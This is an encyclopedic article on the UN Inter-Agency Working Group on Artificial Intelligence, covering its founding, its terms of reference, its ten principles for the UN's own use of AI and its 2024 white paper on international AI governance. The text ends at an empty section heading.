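# The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence

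## How the working group was set up and how it operated

More than 50 organisations of the United Nations system coordinate their work on artificial intelligence (AI) through the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI). UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications and digital standards, lead the group. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), a committee of senior UN officials, created the group in October 2020 and ended its mandate under the committee in October 2025. The group has continued outside the committee, with UNESCO and ITU as its secretariat. Its two main texts are a 2022 set of ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and a 2024 white paper on the international governance of AI.

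### The machinery around the group

UNESCO, the ITU, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's other specialised agencies each have their own founding treaty, member states, budget and governing body, and the UN Secretary-General cannot give them orders. AI spans their fields. In slides from 2024, the ITU listed partnerships on standards for AI in health (with WHO and the intellectual property agency), natural disaster management (with the weather and environment bodies) and farming (with the Food and Agriculture Organization). Without coordination, two agencies could easily build the same tool or give a government conflicting advice.

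The heads of UN organisations meet in the Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), which the Secretary-General chairs. Under the Board, the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) handles policy and programmes, meaning what the agencies tell governments and do in countries, and the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) handles administration and operations. According to the Board's *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2021), all three bodies are meant to promote coherence, and the Board's work has to conform to the mandates that governments have given.

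The HLCP approves the working group's texts, and the CEB then endorses them. Neither step binds governments. An agency can also decline to take part in a plan, as the International Monetary Fund did in 2019 with the CEB's first plan on AI, citing its individual mandate and legal status.

In October 2023 the two committees met jointly and agreed to set up a separate AI task force under HLCM. It was to write a framework for the use of AI inside the UN and look for ways to pool technical capacity, possibly including a shared UN platform for generative AI. The task force's terms of reference (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024) describe IAWG-AI as the workstream for policy coherence and programme coordination. This formally makes the task force responsible for the UN's internal use of AI and the working group responsible for its external work, although the working group had already drafted ethical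 principles for UN bodies' own use of AI in 2022.

### The ITU's road map on capacity

The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) began to examine AI in November 2017. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a topic page on the CEB's website, the agency heads discussed AI, cyberspace and biotechnology as "frontier issues", using analyses from the High-Level Committee on Programmes (HLCP). They also looked for areas where the UN system could support governments. By May 2019, HLCP had finished three linked strategies on AI, the future of work, and education.

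The ITU led the work on AI, which dealt with "capacity development", the UN's term for helping countries acquire the equipment, data, skills and laws they need. It asked the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research institute at Harvard, for an independent paper as a starting point. After three rounds in HLCP, the work resulted in *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map*, which HLCP approved in April 2019 and the UN Chief Executives Board endorsed the following month.

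The road map sorts possible actions by how well anyone understands the effects of AI in the area concerned:

- Where the effects are fairly clear, UN bodies should act at once. The measures here include helping to bring broadband to the half of the world that was then offline, and advising countries on national AI strategies.
- Where there are good hypotheses but thin evidence, they should gather data and run experiments before settling on a policy.
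- Where the technology is too new to judge, they should leave room for experiment and put up guardrails for safety and security.

Priority goes to developing countries, and particularly to the "bottom billion", people in extreme poverty. Agencies are to go through a proper selection process and consider other technical solutions before they choose AI for a project.

The road map was a loose plan of measures that the UN system "may consider pursuing", and it left the choice of metrics and interested agencies until later. The ITU then coordinated the follow-up through the UN bodies involved in AI for Good, its annual summit on AI. In 2020 it compared existing projects with the road map and found gaps. Preetam Maloor, who headed the ITU's work on emerging technologies, presented the findings to HLCP that October. He attributed the gaps to a lack of coordination between agencies, limited resources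 and uncertainty about where the technology was going.

### UNESCO's work on ethics

In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked it to prepare a Recommendation on the ethics of AI, a non-binding text that would be the first global standard on the subject. Experts appointed by UNESCO published a first draft in May 2020. HLCP had planned to discuss AI ethics in Paris in April 2020, but the pandemic prevented that session, and the committee discussed the subject online on 29 July, in its first fully virtual meeting.

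According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020), the main business of the consultation was a joint comment from the UN system on UNESCO's draft. Twelve UN bodies had prepared the comment under UNESCO's lead. Committee members broadly supported it, but several wanted bolder language, including a call for a stronger international legal framework. Others pressed for children's rights, attention to gender bias, environmental protection and a duty of due diligence on companies.

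Some members also wanted definitions, starting with "ethics" and "artificial intelligence". Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO Assistant Director-General who moderated the meeting, replied that the UN system might not have definitions of either term that all its parts could accept, and that trying to define them could distract from the Recommendation.

UNESCO revised the comment, HLCP approved it, and the committee's secretary sent it to the experts on 28 August. The comment, *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (UN Chief Executives Board, 2020), opens by calling the draft "a solid foundation" and offering general suggestions for the next version. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, and the working group later turned it into the UN's own ethical principles.

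### The decision of October 2020

The idea of a working group came out of the same July meeting. A discussion paper, also written by the twelve bodies, set out what the UN system should do next and proposed an inter-agency group on the ethics of AI that UNESCO could coordinate. HLCP members liked the idea but disagreed about the group's scope. Some wanted it to cover only the ethics of AI. Others wanted it to cover AI more broadly, including data protection and the environment, or the ethics of other new technologies such as neurotechnology and genomics, or digital issues in general, such as connectivity. Members also suggested several agencies to co-lead the group with UNESCO. The committee postponed the decision until the autumn.

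When HLCP returned to the proposal on 1 October 2020, UNESCO had prepared a scoping paper and the proposal had changed. The committee settled on a group that would cover AI as a whole, which was wider than ethics but narrower than all frontier technology, and the ITU would share the lead. Ramos described the aim as joining the ethical and technological pillars of the UN. The ITU's representatives welcomed this and argued that HLCP's two tracks on AI, ethics and capacity development, would work better as one. The joint lead therefore followed from the earlier work, since UNESCO brought the ethics track and the ITU brought the road map along with its unfinished list of gaps.

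In its formal conclusion, the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) approved the group under the two agencies and asked them to circulate draft terms of reference electronically (UN Chief Executives Board, *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fortieth session*, 2020, para. 18).

The discussion before that sentence was much more ambitious. Members wanted the group to carry out the road map, give UN bodies guidance on AI, share lessons, build the UN's own skills and connect with the resident coordinators, who head UN teams in individual countries. They also wanted it to avoid duplicating the Internet Governance Forum, the Secretary-General's data strategy and several other processes already under way. Young UN, a staff network, asked for engagement with technology companies and with young people beyond the "privileged" ones. Several members also saw a need for an intergovernmental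 mechanism to set global standards and agree on regulation. A group of agency staff could not be such a mechanism, and HLCP did not try to make it one.

### The terms of reference

The two agencies had the terms ready by March 2021, but the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) has given two accounts of who approved them. According to its current page on the group, *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, HLCP approved them that month. According to an earlier version, *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group itself approved them at its inaugural meeting in March, and HLCP endorsed them afterwards.

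The session records do not settle the matter. HLCP met on 29 and 30 March 2021, but the topics in the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 41st Session* (2021) are the committee's working methods and future work, and biodiversity, not AI. Since HLCP had asked to review the draft electronically, its members most likely consented by correspondence, in which case both accounts may be right about the month. The public copy of the terms does not help, because it is still labelled "draft".

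The mission is to bring together the UN's expertise in setting norms and its expertise in running programmes, so that policy on AI is coherent across the system and programmes are coordinated. Four tasks follow from it, and the group's later work supplies an example of each:

- **Exchange of information inside the UN system.** In June 2022 the group held a closed session in Geneva at which staff from 40 agencies could present what they were working on.
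- **Stronger capacity inside the system.** One workstream took up guidelines for procurement, a subject HLCP members had raised in October 2020, when they welcomed the idea of putting UN buyers and AI experts together to study standards.
- **Contributions to existing efforts.** The group's white paper went to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the experts whom the Secretary-General convened in 2023 to propose how AI should be governed internationally.
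- **Cooperation between agencies in helping member states build capacity.** The group's "AI Readiness Tools" appear to belong here.

All four tasks are about helping and connecting. None gives the group authority over an agency's projects or budget, or a role in negotiating rules between governments. The group could not issue a text in the name of the UN system without HLCP and the CEB, and it had no means of acting when an agency ignored its advice.

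The terms also make the group "timebound" without giving an end date. In October 2024, HLCP allowed the group another 12 months.

### Who ran it, and how

The senior-level co-chairs were Gabriela Ramos for UNESCO and Tomas Lamanauskas, Deputy Secretary-General of the ITU, according to the CEB's earlier page and the ITU's 2024 slides. Lamanauskas took up his post only in January 2023, so he cannot have been there from the beginning. Before then, the ITU's *Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* (2022), a programme entry for the closed session in June 2022, lists two working-level officials as co-leads, Maloor, who had presented the gap analysis in 2020, and Clare Stark, UNESCO's UN coordination officer. They probably did most of the day-to-day running, though the entry gives only their titles.

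The terms allowed any member or observer of HLCP to join. Each was to have a senior focal point, and a wider community of staff who worked on AI in practice was to form around the focal points. The group would meet online, follow a workplan with performance metrics, and report to HLCP as needed. It held further meetings in September, presumably of 2021 (the CEB's page has a typo in the year), to draw up the workplan.

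The working group's reporting to HLCP is the best publicly documented part of how it operated. AI was on HLCP's agenda in October 2021, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 42nd Session* (2021). The chair's outline of HLCP's London session the following spring, in the Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-third session* (2022), includes an update from the working group. HLCP approved the ethical principles in July 2022 and the white paper in March 2024, and received a final report in October 2025.

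The group's own meetings are much harder to follow. Two were held in rooms in Geneva during the ITU's annual forum on the information society, and both were closed. The ITU's *Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* (2023) gives the agenda for the one on 15 March 2023, which was by invitation only and lasted two hours. Members were to discuss their workstreams, that year's AI for Good summit and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments were then preparing and adopted in 2024. What they said is not public. The CEB's topic page on AI lists HLCP's session reports and the group's finished texts, but no minutes, workplan or results against the performance metrics, so an outsider cannot tell what planned work the group dropped.

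### Members

The group grew, at least by its leaders' count. The ITU reported 40 agencies in June 2022, over 40 in March 2023, and "40+ entities" in 2024. The CEB's topic page, in a passage written after the mandate ended, gives a figure of nearly 50. The ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, which describes the group as it stands now, gives over 50. Part of the increase may come from the change in wording, because "entity" includes departments of the UN Secretariat that are not agencies.

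These are totals, and the CEB's pages on the group don't name the members. The closest available list is of the twelve bodies that prepared the joint comment on UNESCO's draft in 2020, before the group existed. They were UNESCO, the ITU, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration, the UN human rights office, the children's fund UNICEF, the Office on Drugs and Crime, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, the data initiative Global Pulse, UN-Women, and the office of the Secretary-General's adviser on digital cooperation. Most of them probably joined the group, since they had proposed it. The list is evidence of which bodies cared about AI ethics in 2020, but it cannot show which of the group's some 50 members did the work afterwards.

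### Workstreams and smaller products

Most of the work was meant to happen in sub-teams, each with a lead, which reported to the whole group and, where necessary, to HLCP. The CEB's earlier page lists workstreams on ethics and human rights, capacity development, procurement guidelines, education, justice, industry and foresight, among others. By 2024 the ITU counted more than ten workstreams. Several continued work that HLCP had already started. One of the three strategies of 2019 was on education, and HLCP had an informal network on foresight, which UNESCO wanted the new group to work with.

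Beyond the two main texts, the ITU's slides list two joint products, an "AI/SME Toolkit" for small and medium-sized enterprises and the AI Readiness Tools. The slides contain no information about who wrote either product, which countries or firms used it, or what resulted. They are therefore evidence that some workstreams produced something, but not that it had any effect.

The same slide credits the group with the UN system's input to UNESCO's Recommendation. The twelve bodies finished their comment in August 2020, about five weeks before HLCP agreed to create the group, so the slide gives the group too much credit unless the ITU meant a later contribution.

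## The ten principles for the UN's own use of AI

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted on 23 November 2021, is mainly for governments. It consists of four broad values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, such as education, health and labour. It covers a UN agency only loosely, as one of many "AI actors", meaning anyone who takes part in designing, financing, running or using an AI system. Agencies needed narrower guidance on what they could do with their own software, and the working group had a draft ready within about eight months.

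### Drafting and approval

UNESCO and the Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT), the UN Secretariat's technology department, co-led the drafting, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's introductory web page, *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The ITU did not co-lead this workstream.

HLCP considered the draft on 28 July 2022, at an online meeting between its regular sessions. Its chair, Guy Ryder, who also headed the International Labour Organization, told members that the UN now had to show its commitment to AI ethics in practice. Clare Stark of UNESCO and Lambert Hogenhout of OICT presented the ten principles. The working group expected that a standard set of principles would make it easier for agencies to share data and work together on AI systems.

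According to the UN Chief Executives Board's record of the meeting, members supported the draft but repeatedly asked how it would be implemented. They wanted sector-specific guidance, money, and ways to monitor whether agencies followed the principles. There were also calls for legal accountability mechanisms and a proposal to certify AI systems before deployment. The committee approved the draft on condition that the drafters took account of the comments, and the CEB endorsed the final text in September 2022 as document CEB/2022/2/Add.1.

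### What the principles ask

The Principles cover the whole life of an AI system, including systems that an agency buys. They ask the following of a UN organisation:

1. *Do no harm.* It should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm to individuals or groups. It should respect human rights at every stage and monitor unintended effects as well as intended ones.
2. *Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality.* It should be able to justify using AI at all, and also the particular method. The use has to suit the context and go no further than is necessary and proportionate for a legitimate aim within the organisation's mandate.
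3. *Safety and security.* It should identify and reduce the risks of accidents and attacks for as long as the system exists.
4. *Fairness and non-discrimination.* It should aim for a just distribution of benefits, risks and costs, and prevent bias and stigma.
5. *Sustainability.* It should keep assessing social, economic and environmental effects, including those on future generations, and act on the harmful ones.
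6. *Right to privacy, data protection and data governance.* It must respect people's rights over their data, and should have adequate protection in place when it considers using AI.
7. *Human autonomy and oversight.* People must be able to oversee the system, decide whether and when to use it, and override its decisions. As a rule, the organisation must not cede to AI any decision about life and death or any other decision that affects fundamental human rights.
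8. *Transparency and explainability.* Staff should be able to understand and trace how the system reaches a result. When AI informs a decision about someone's rights, services or benefits, the organisation should tell that person and give the reasons in terms they can follow.
9. *Responsibility and accountability.* It should have oversight, impact assessment, audit and protection for whistle-blowers. Responsibility for a decision based on AI has to rest with a human being or a legal entity, and the organisation should investigate harm.
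10. *Inclusion and participation.* It should consult affected communities, starting when it defines what the system is for, and promote gender equality.

### What the working group kept and left out

Most of this comes directly from the Recommendation, which has a different set of ten principles. The UN's list splits the Recommendation's first principle, "Proportionality and Do No Harm", in two. It omits "Awareness and literacy", which is about educating the public. From a principle on "multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance", it keeps participation but drops states' right to regulate data in their territory.

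The UN principles also define fairness more narrowly than the Recommendation does. In the Recommendation, fairness includes closing digital divides, equity between urban and rural areas, and a duty of solidarity for the most technologically advanced countries. An agency can do little about these when it buys a chatbot, so the UN version is about the effects of the agency's own systems.

More seriously, the ten principles contain no equivalent of the Recommendation's statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Their human rights language probably rules out both practices, but someone has to make that argument case by case.

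The UN principles are stricter on human control than the UNESCO text they are modelled on. UNESCO's rule is that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The working group extended this to other decisions that affect fundamental rights, which for a humanitarian agency could include decisions about food, shelter or refugee status.

### An illustration: ranking households for aid

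Suppose an aid agency has food for 6,000 of the 10,000 households in a district hit by drought. A company offers it a model that uses satellite images and mobile phone records to rank the households by need.

Necessity and proportionality come first, because they determine whether the agency should use the model at all. It would have to compare the model with a simpler method, such as a short questionnaire. If the questionnaire misses 19% of the neediest households and the model misses 18%, the gain hardly justifies collecting everyone's phone records. Collecting them may be justified, though, if the questionnaire takes four months and people are already starving.

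Fairness requires the agency to check more than the average error. Widows who share a neighbour's phone may leave almost no data of their own, and the model could rank them inaccurately while performing well overall. The principle of participation requires the agency to talk to the community before it settles on the data, which makes it more likely to learn about shared phones. The agency also has to ask who else could get hold of the records, particularly if there is an armed conflict in the area.

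Food aid in a famine can be a matter of life and death, so the model may advise but a person has to decide. An officer who must confirm 400 rankings a day has no real opportunity to override the model, even if the system allows it. Any household left off the list should be told why and that a model played a part. The Recommendation is more specific about how people can challenge the decision. It says they should be able to take their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it.

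Some of these demands conflict. If the agency explains exactly how the ranking works, some families may hide a motorcycle or a second phone to move up the list. The Recommendation acknowledges such tensions and calls for assessing them in context. The Principles also set no numerical limits, leaving the agency to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable and who signs off on it.

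### Who checks, and what happens if an agency does not comply

The Principles are guidance for all UN system organisations. The CEB's endorsement gives them the backing of the executive heads but does not change any agency's staff or procurement rules. The CEB's terms of reference for HLCM's later task force on AI mention the Principles alongside "binding standards on personal data protection" but do not call the Principles binding.

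At the July 2022 meeting, Stark and Hogenhout recommended following up with training, technical standards, internal policies with oversight mechanisms, and assessment frameworks to verify whether a system complies. In its formal conclusion, HLCP only approved the text and sent it to the CEB. The committee set no deadline for agencies, did not ask them to report on compliance, and did not assign anyone to check it.

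An agency that ignores the Principles therefore faces no penalty under them. Pressure has to come from its own auditors, its governing body or its donors. People outside the agency have fewer options, because UN organisations generally have immunity from national courts. A family that lost food aid because of a faulty ranking would normally depend on the agency's own complaints procedure.

The Joint Inspection Unit, which conducts independent reviews across the UN system, could examine how agencies apply the Principles. However, its chair, Conrod Hunte, said in an interview in UN Today in April 2026 that its authority does not lie in binding instructions. The unit's 2026 programme, also published in UN Today, lists six system-wide reviews. None is specifically about AI, though one on the governance and oversight of digital transformation may well touch on it.

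### Evidence of uptake

The fullest survey of AI inside the UN is the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), which came from the HLCM task force two years after the Principles. A subgroup of the task force held six working meetings and more than 20 consultation calls with entities that had volunteered or been suggested by task force members. Over 30 entities sent written feedback. The subgroup took its project data from existing surveys and catalogues instead of sending every organisation a new questionnaire, so the data have no response rate.

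It had 716 projects from over 50 entities, not counting duplicates. About half (353) were activities such as reports, courses and working groups. The other 363 were actual or planned uses of AI, two thirds of them in programme areas such as climate, education and nutrition, and the rest in functions such as finance and human resources. Some of these uses are similar to the illustration above. UNICEF piloted a system for detecting suspicious transactions in cash aid, and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is experimenting with predicting the movements of displaced people.

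The catalogue is much less informative about policies. Its 43 entries under "strategies, standards, policies, principles" include advice to others, such as UNESCO's guidance for governments on AI in education, so they do not show that 43 organisations have AI policies. An entry for a project also does not mean that anyone checked the project against the Principles.

The subgroup classed 90% of the uses as mostly custom-built, but in July 2022 the working group's co-leads had told HLCP that most AI systems used in the UN came from outside developers. Both statements may be true, since an agency can commission a custom tool from a company, and staff who use a commercial assistant may never report it as a project. This matters for the Principles because an agency has less control over a product it buys and may be unable to explain how it works.

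The UN system reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), although better reporting could account for part of the rise.

The clearest sign that the Principles had some influence is the task force's other product, a framework for a model AI policy, which builds on them. HLCM adopted the framework in Bern in October 2024, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its forty-eighth session* (2024). The framework adds some of the procedures that the Principles lack. Agencies would sort AI uses into tiers from low to very high risk, with guidelines for reducing and monitoring the risk in each tier, and divide accountability between departments.

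The report's summary refers to "minimum standards, such as mandatory risk assessments", but the account of the discussion calls the framework "a non-mandatory guide". The most likely reading is that risk assessments become mandatory once an agency writes them into its own policy, which no agency has to do. The task force then closed, and HLCM left the follow-up to existing groups.

A year later, the UN's technology heads compared their use of AI in an online meeting. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) 29* (2025) reports that, in a survey and interviews among them, most entities had fewer than five AI tools in place, with many more planned or in development, and some of the work was duplicated. It does not give the number of respondents. The low figure is compatible with the 716 projects, since half of those were not tools and many pilots never reach regular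 use, as only a handful had at UNHCR.

Some agencies had detailed rules by then. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was tracking over 160 possible uses of AI, had a Responsible AI Framework written with help from representatives of 12 departments. Proposals went through automated sorting and then a detailed risk review. But the IMF based the framework on its own risk categories, and the account of its presentation does not mention the Principles. UNHCR also had guidelines on responsible AI.

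The same meeting covered agentic AI, which pursues goals and takes actions with little supervision. UNICEF's speaker, Henrietta Ridley, argued that the existing principles remain essential but need additions, including limits on what an agent may do alone and a way to verify the identity of other organisations' agents. The technology heads recommended extending the principles in this direction and planned a draft UN strategy by mid-2026.

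### Whether voluntary principles make a difference

The Principles have arguably changed little. HLCP members asked for monitoring and enforcement in 2022 and got neither. The number of AI projects still rose quickly, and the model policy that followed was also voluntary. An agency under pressure to save money can endorse all ten principles and still buy whatever a vendor offers, particularly when the people affected cannot challenge it in court.

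One defence of the non-binding Principles is that binding rules were never realistic among independent agencies, and that each agency would have had to write its own policy anyway. With a common text, they at least start from the same list of questions. The World Food Programme (WFP, 2022) welcomed the Principles for giving it "greater certainty" in its work on AI. A shared standard could also help agencies negotiate jointly with large technology companies, whose prices and restrictive terms worried HLCM's members in 2024.

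The reply is convincing about policy writing, because the task force did use the Principles as its starting point. The evidence that they affect decisions about actual systems is much weaker. The IMF's example suggests that a well-resourced organisation would have written careful rules without them, so the Principles probably matter most to smaller agencies that lack the staff and money to write their own rules from scratch. Those agencies are also the least able to pay for the audits and impact assessments that the Principles call for.

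## The white paper on AI governance

The working group's White Paper examines which existing UN rules and institutions could help govern AI internationally. Its path to publication is better documented than that of any other paper the group has produced.

### From Copenhagen to publication

The request came from the joint session of HLCP and HLCM in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023. The committees' chairs, Inger Andersen of the UN Environment Programme and Catherine Pollard of the UN Secretariat, led the session, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). Researchers were then proposing new international bodies for AI, some modelled on the UN's nuclear and climate bodies. The Secretary-General launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI about three weeks later, on 26 October.

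The committees asked the working group to study institutions that could serve as models for governing AI globally, and existing norms, including international law, that could apply to AI. The request is in the Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its forty-sixth session* (2023). A first draft was due by the end of the year and a full draft by March.

The agency heads discussed AI governance at their own meeting on 9 and 10 November. According to the Board's *Summary of deliberations* (2023), they thought that voluntary commitments by companies are hard to enforce, that treaties are hard to negotiate and amend, and that companies may ignore non-binding texts. The heads wanted an analysis of the pros and cons of existing institutions, and they offered the coming paper to the Advisory Body.

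The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) started from recent research on possible AI institutions. According to an annex, it also drew on a survey sent to 57 UN bodies, which received 45 replies, and on video interviews with ten bodies, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. The Advisory Body's co-chairs received the preliminary findings in December 2023.

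HLCP discussed the full draft in New York at its session of 11 and 12 March 2024 and approved it "subject to the incorporation of final inputs from members", according to the Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024). Members could still amend the draft, and a consultation across the UN system followed. This explains why the CEB's website dates the approval to March while the paper's cover has the date 16 April 2024.

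HLCP then sent the paper to the CEB for endorsement, and the Board issued it as an addendum to the summary of its session in Santiago on 2 and 3 May. The record of the endorsement is a little unclear. In the published text, the Board endorses "the outcome" in one place and welcomes it in another, and "the outcome" could refer to the decisions in Copenhagen. The official UN version is dated 9 August. One of its footnotes cites an encyclopaedia article of 15 July, so someone was still revising at least the references more than two months after the Board met.

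### Existing rules that could apply to AI

In their survey replies, UN bodies identified over 50 laws and other instruments relevant to AI. The drafters discuss them under four headings:

- **Instruments on AI itself.** These include UNESCO's Recommendation and the ITU's technical standards, of which the ITU had published over 100 and was developing another 120.
- **Instruments on related subjects**, such as data protection and information on digital platforms.
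- **International law that could apply to AI**, above all human rights treaties, but also copyright and labour conventions.
- **Agreements on other global problems**, such as the ozone layer and tobacco, which may hold lessons for AI.

Some older law applies to AI without mentioning it. The 2019 guidelines on a children's rights treaty encourage governments to cover "representations of non-existing children" in their laws on child sexual abuse material. The working group considers this directly relevant to deepfakes. It also suggests that biased hiring software could fall under the convention on discrimination against women.

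The group concludes from the ozone and tobacco agreements that a narrow subject makes agreement easier. Governments could agree to replace particular chemicals in refrigerators once the scientific evidence was clear. The group therefore expects faster progress on specific uses of AI than on AI as a whole.

The annex of instruments has 72 entries, counting all the ITU's standards as one. It marks 25 as legally binding, none of which is in the column for instruments on AI. One of the 25, the Sendai Framework on disaster risk, is marked incorrectly because it is a voluntary agreement. The list ranges from the main human rights covenants to a UN guide to lean manufacturing. The white paper does not assess the quality of the instruments, so the total is evidence of how much UN bodies have written but not of how well any of it would control AI.

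The group found no internationally coordinated way for people harmed by AI to seek redress. It suggested that an international or regional committee could hear complaints, particularly after people had exhausted the remedies in their own country. It also saw a case for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk AI. The paper's recommendations include neither idea, although they are two of its most concrete proposals.

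### Institutions as models

The group then looked at what an international system for AI would have to do. It chose four functions where it saw gaps and studied bodies that already perform them in other fields.

| Function | Bodies studied | What the group took from them |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The UN's expert panels on climate change and biodiversity | Assessments by independent experts from many disciplines help governments agree on what to do |
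| Agreeing on norms and standards | ITU, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization, and the UN Environment Programme's work on chemicals and ozone | Technical standards can require features such as fail-safe design, but governments and other affected groups need to take part in writing them |
| Coordinating regulation, monitoring and enforcement | The UN agencies for civil aviation (ICAO) and shipping (IMO), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Their audits, voting rules and ways of updating standards are useful examples, within limits |
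| Supporting development | The physics laboratory CERN, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the UN Development Programme | Countries can pool money for expensive research, and programmes should fit local needs |

Aviation shows how an agency without enforcement powers can still have a strong effect. ICAO's council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. Countries must comply unless they register their disapproval or notify ICAO that their own rules differ, and ICAO audits how well they oversee their airlines. ICAO cannot punish a country that fails, but US authorities can bar flights that do not meet its standards from American airspace, as the White Paper notes in a footnote. Many countries have also written the standards into national law. The IAEA instead relies on inspections under binding agreements with individual states, and it reports violations to the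 UN Security Council.

The group gives two reasons why AI is a harder case. Governments took decades to agree on the safety of aircraft, ships and nuclear material, but they still disagree about how safe AI needs to be, and companies are releasing new models at record speed. AI is also more dispersed, and some of it is open-source. This dispersal is probably the more serious problem for the aviation model. Officials can turn back an aircraft when it enters their country's airspace, but they have no comparable checkpoint for a model that anyone can download.

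The white paper's comparison with CERN is less convincing. CERN costs over a billion Swiss francs a year, more than one country or a handful could easily pay. To show that AI also needs pooled funding, the paper cites a March 2023 estimate that training a large language model could cost between $2.4 million and $4 million, which a single government could easily afford. The case for a "CERN for AI" would need evidence about much larger projects.

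The group found that UN bodies differ widely in how they involve companies. At the ITU, companies take part in decisions on standards. The World Health Organization collects their technical advice, but has experts filter it and leaves the vote to governments. The group recommends neutrality and safeguards against companies capturing the process, but does not choose between the two arrangements.

The white paper gives examples of fast decision-making. The ITU can approve some technical standards in as little as five weeks, and the maritime labour convention has an opt-out procedure for amendments that avoids a slow round of ratification. The paper acknowledges that agility is much easier to achieve in a project than in a negotiation among all member states.

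The white paper concludes that several UN bodies should share the governance of AI and coordinate with each other. In cybersecurity, its main example, the ITU helps countries set up teams to respond to attacks, the Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, and the disarmament office deals with states' use of digital technology in matters of peace and security. This arrangement uses expertise that a new agency would take years to acquire. It is less obviously suited to general-purpose models, which cut across all these mandates. Most of the evidence came from UN bodies describing their own work, and the group's members had an interest in the conclusion because a new AI agency could have taken some of that work from them.

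### Severe risks from advanced AI

The White Paper's summary begins with the concerns of "numerous global leaders about the existential risks of AI", meaning risks to the survival of humanity, but the paper covers them only briefly after that. One sentence in the body calls for further deliberation on the UN's role in addressing existential risks and complex AI-driven attacks on state assets. The version in the recommendations is more cautious and concerns whether the UN can play a role at all.

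The group wants quick decisions and quick access to money after "extreme AI incidents", such as a large attack on critical infrastructure, and cites the UN refugee agency's experience of emergencies. It also points out that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons protect peaceful uses of science while restricting dangerous ones. An annex on ten kinds of AI risk has no entry for loss of human control over advanced systems. The body of the paper mentions announcements about artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, as an example of what can cause market hype.

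The survey probably explains much of why the white paper gives severe risks little space. Most respondents put biased data, discrimination and the digital divide among the top three risks for the UN to address, followed by misinformation, hasty deployment and cybersecurity. These risks are closer to the agencies' existing work. The group did not investigate how likely the severe risks are, so the brief coverage is not evidence that they are small.

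### The recommendations and who they are for

The White Paper makes six general recommendations to the UN system and the Advisory Body: base AI governance on international law and human rights, use the UN's existing expertise, adapt incentives and safeguards to different kinds of AI, provide for a full range of functions from research to monitoring, build on current initiatives, and connect AI governance with data governance.

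Nine more specific recommendations are for the UN system alone:

1. Present all UN instruments on AI as one toolbox for governments and others.
2. Write a taxonomy of the principles and technical points in existing instruments, with guidance on applying them.
3. Adopt or update internal policies on AI in UN bodies, building on the work of HLCM's task force.
4. Expand and link the UN's "observatories", which collect national policies and good practice.
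5. Strengthen existing expert networks so that they can build scientific consensus and report on important developments.
6. Hire and keep more AI specialists.
7. Set up "sandboxes", in this case forums where governments, companies and others can develop and test ways of assessing AI risks.
8. Make more use of foresight, the systematic study of possible futures.
9. Invest in skills, data, computing power, regulation and procurement, particularly to help developing countries.

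None of the fifteen recommendations is addressed to governments or companies, although the white paper accepts that companies drive most AI development and that enforcement depends on governments. That fits the group's limited mandate, but the looseness of the nine specific recommendations is harder to explain. The group did not name a lead agency, a deadline or a budget for any of them, which made it easy for every UN body to agree with them and wait for another to act.

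### The discussion in HLCP

Committee members strongly supported the draft, and the session report contains no outright objection to it. They mostly suggested additions, and wanted the paper to recognise AI's effects on peace, financial stability, decent work, international shipping and gender equality. They also warned that AI can make it harder to distinguish civilian from malicious uses, and that the risks would change as the technology developed. The published version's annex on risks covers jobs and gender bias but has no entry on financial stability or shipping.

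Members also asked for more help for UN staff, who would need to understand AI before they could advise governments on it. They liked the proposed toolbox because it might reveal duplication among the agencies' initiatives. Members wanted developing countries to have an equal say and suggested using existing forums to reach companies and civil society.

The co-chairs mostly agreed with what they heard. Lamanauskas acknowledged the need for training and for a stronger voice for developing countries, and said the group could look further into the role of companies. He also wanted it to work quickly and in stages because the technology was changing fast. Ramos recalled what the committees had asked for and argued that the paper showed the group's value as a coordination mechanism. In the published account, neither responded to the individual risks that members had added.

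Andersen, who chaired the session, wanted the paper finished in time for the Advisory Body to use it. HLCP also asked the working group to propose ways to improve coordination within the UN, and the committee received the proposal that October.

### Influence on the Advisory Body and the Compact

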